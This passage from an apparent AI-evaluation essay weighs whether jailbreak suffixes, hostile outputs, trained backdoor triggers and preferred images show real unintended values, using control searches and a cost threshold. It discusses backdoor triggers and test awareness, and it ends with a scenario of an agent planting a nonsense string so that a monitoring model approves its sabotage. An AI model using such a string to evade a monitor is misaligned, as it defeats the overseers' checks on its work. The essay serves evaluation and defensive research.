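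By this standard, a suffix that activates a feature named "proxy objectives" would score no higher than 5 unless the feature affected what the model did. But showing that the feature affected the model's behaviour doesn't show how the behaviour changed. In Anthropic's audit, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher for awareness of being tested, and cheema objects that the card gives little information about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A report on a suffix should include the size and direction of the effect, for instance by suppressing the internal state and measuring how often the model then complies.

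### How a control search would work

Researchers would run the same search on the same model towards harmful targets and equally improbable harmless ones, such as advice to keep shoes in the refrigerator, with the same suffix length and computing limit. If *T* is the median number of rounds that a search needs to succeed, the result is

*R* = *T*(harmless targets) / *T*(harmful targets).

If both kinds of target take about 200 rounds, *R* is about 1. If the harmful targets take only 20, *R* is about 10, and the researchers should look for an explanation. They should count searches that never succeed as taking longer than the limit, because leaving them out would make difficult targets look easy.

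A model could have a bad value even if the ratio is near 1. Safety training makes harmful targets harder to reach, and this might cancel out an underlying readiness to do harm. Researchers could check by attacking a refusal unrelated to harm. For example, a company might train its assistant never to discuss a competitor's products. If suffixes defeat that rule as easily as they defeat the rule against helping car thieves, they probably work against refusals in general.

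For case B, the control search should reward only length, and researchers should count the hostile replies. If 2% are hostile with both optimised and random strings, the optimisation hasn't revealed a tendency towards hostility. A rise to 40% with optimised strings would need an explanation, which might only be that long, hostile rants are common in the pretraining text.

### Verdicts on the four cases

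The table applies the seven items to the cases described earlier. Each verdict rates how strong the evidence is that the model has a value its developers didn't intend.

| | A: suffix on a harmful request | B: unrequested hostile text | C: trained trigger | D: preferred static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the input | Search for an opening that agrees to help | Search for hostile text | Chosen in training | Search for an image the model prefers |
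| Search effort | Hundreds of rounds using the weights of open models | Guided search | None for someone who knows the string, perhaps impossible for others | Hundreds of steps using the weights |
| Source of the aim | The user | The attacker | Whoever trained the model | The search rewarded preference but did not specify what the image should show |
| Competence and persistence | Competent, but not known to outlast the user's interest | Fluent but inconsistent | Depends on the training | Models return to the image but give up little for it |
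| Internal evidence | Refusal falls, and recognition of harm may remain | Little | A mechanism that checks for the trigger would be telling | Doesn't separate preference from misperception |
| Nearby natural inputs | Refuses the plain request | Rarely hostile when given only the string's one meaningful word | Behaves well without the trigger | Ordinary pleasant pictures score lower than the static |
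| Control search | A similar search forced out an arbitrary number | Needs a search that doesn't reward hostility | Says little about a password-like trigger | Needs a search for an arbitrary choice |
| Verdict | Weak | Weak | Strong for a conditional disposition, and for a value if the behaviour adapts to obstacles | Weak to moderate |
| What would change it | The model keeps promoting theft after the user loses interest | Hostility appears often when the search rewards only length | The behaviour turns out to be a fixed reflex | The model knows the image is static and still neglects its work to see it |

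Case C gets the strongest verdict because of how the behaviour got into the model. The trigger can be as meaningless as the suffix in case A, so an assessor who doesn't know the training history should be less confident about both cases, although the behavioural tests can help tell them apart.

Case D gets a slightly stronger verdict than case A because the search acted directly on the model's preferences, and models then chose to see the images again. The main doubt is that they may have mistaken the static for kittens or smiling families. The control in the table would help with another doubt by showing whether a search can make a model choose any option, even one it rates as unpleasant on every other measure.

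### The costs of the two errors

An assessor who mistakes a model's value for a glitch may block the adversarial string and consider the problem solved. The model would still have the value and could act on it later, even without an attacker or a suspicious input that a filter could detect. Training against the known string could also make the problem harder to find, because some models trained this way have learned to recognise their trigger more precisely.

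Reporting a glitch as a value also does harm. Developers might try to retrain a value that was never there, or withhold a useful model without fixing the actual weakness. If every jailbreak counted as proof of bad intentions, developers would have less reason to search for jailbreaks and publish the results. Readers would learn to ignore such findings, including the few that mattered.

How sure an assessor needs to be depends on these costs. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the bad value, *M* the cost of missing it, and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Treating the failure as a glitch has an expected cost of *pM*, while treating it as a value costs (1 − *p*)*F*. Treating it as a value is cheaper when

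*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If the response is a few weeks of extra testing, and missing a bad value would be 20 times as harmful, the threshold is about 5%. If the response is to withhold the model for a year, and that would do half as much harm as missing a bad value, the threshold is about 33%. In the earlier example, a suffix raised the probability from 20% to 21%. Both figures are above the first threshold and below the second, so the extra tests were justified even before anyone found the suffix, and withholding the model on grounds of bad values is still not justified.

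### Unsafe without being misaligned

A developer may have to withhold a model that has no bad values. The harm from misuse depends on how many people attack the model, how often they succeed and what they can do with the result. If attackers make 50,000 serious attempts in a month and 0.3% succeed, they get dangerous help 150 times.

Anthropic's releases show that the two judgements can differ. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. The model's values don't explain this difference in access. Conversely, a model with bad values may pose little danger if it isn't capable enough to act on them. METR's October judgement relied largely on limited capability, so it is better evidence about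 current safety than about values.

A report should therefore give separate conclusions about safety and alignment. For case A, these might be that the model is unsafe to release without better protection and that the evidence of a bad value is weak. The first conclusion is a reason to add filters, strengthen refusals or restrict access, and the second is a reason to run the tests that could change that conclusion.

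The distinction is harder to maintain when one AI model monitors another. Suppose a developer uses a well-meaning model to check an agent's work for sabotage, and a nonsense string makes the monitor approve anything. The monitor has only malfunctioned, but an agent with bad values could put the string in its own work to get its sabotage approved.
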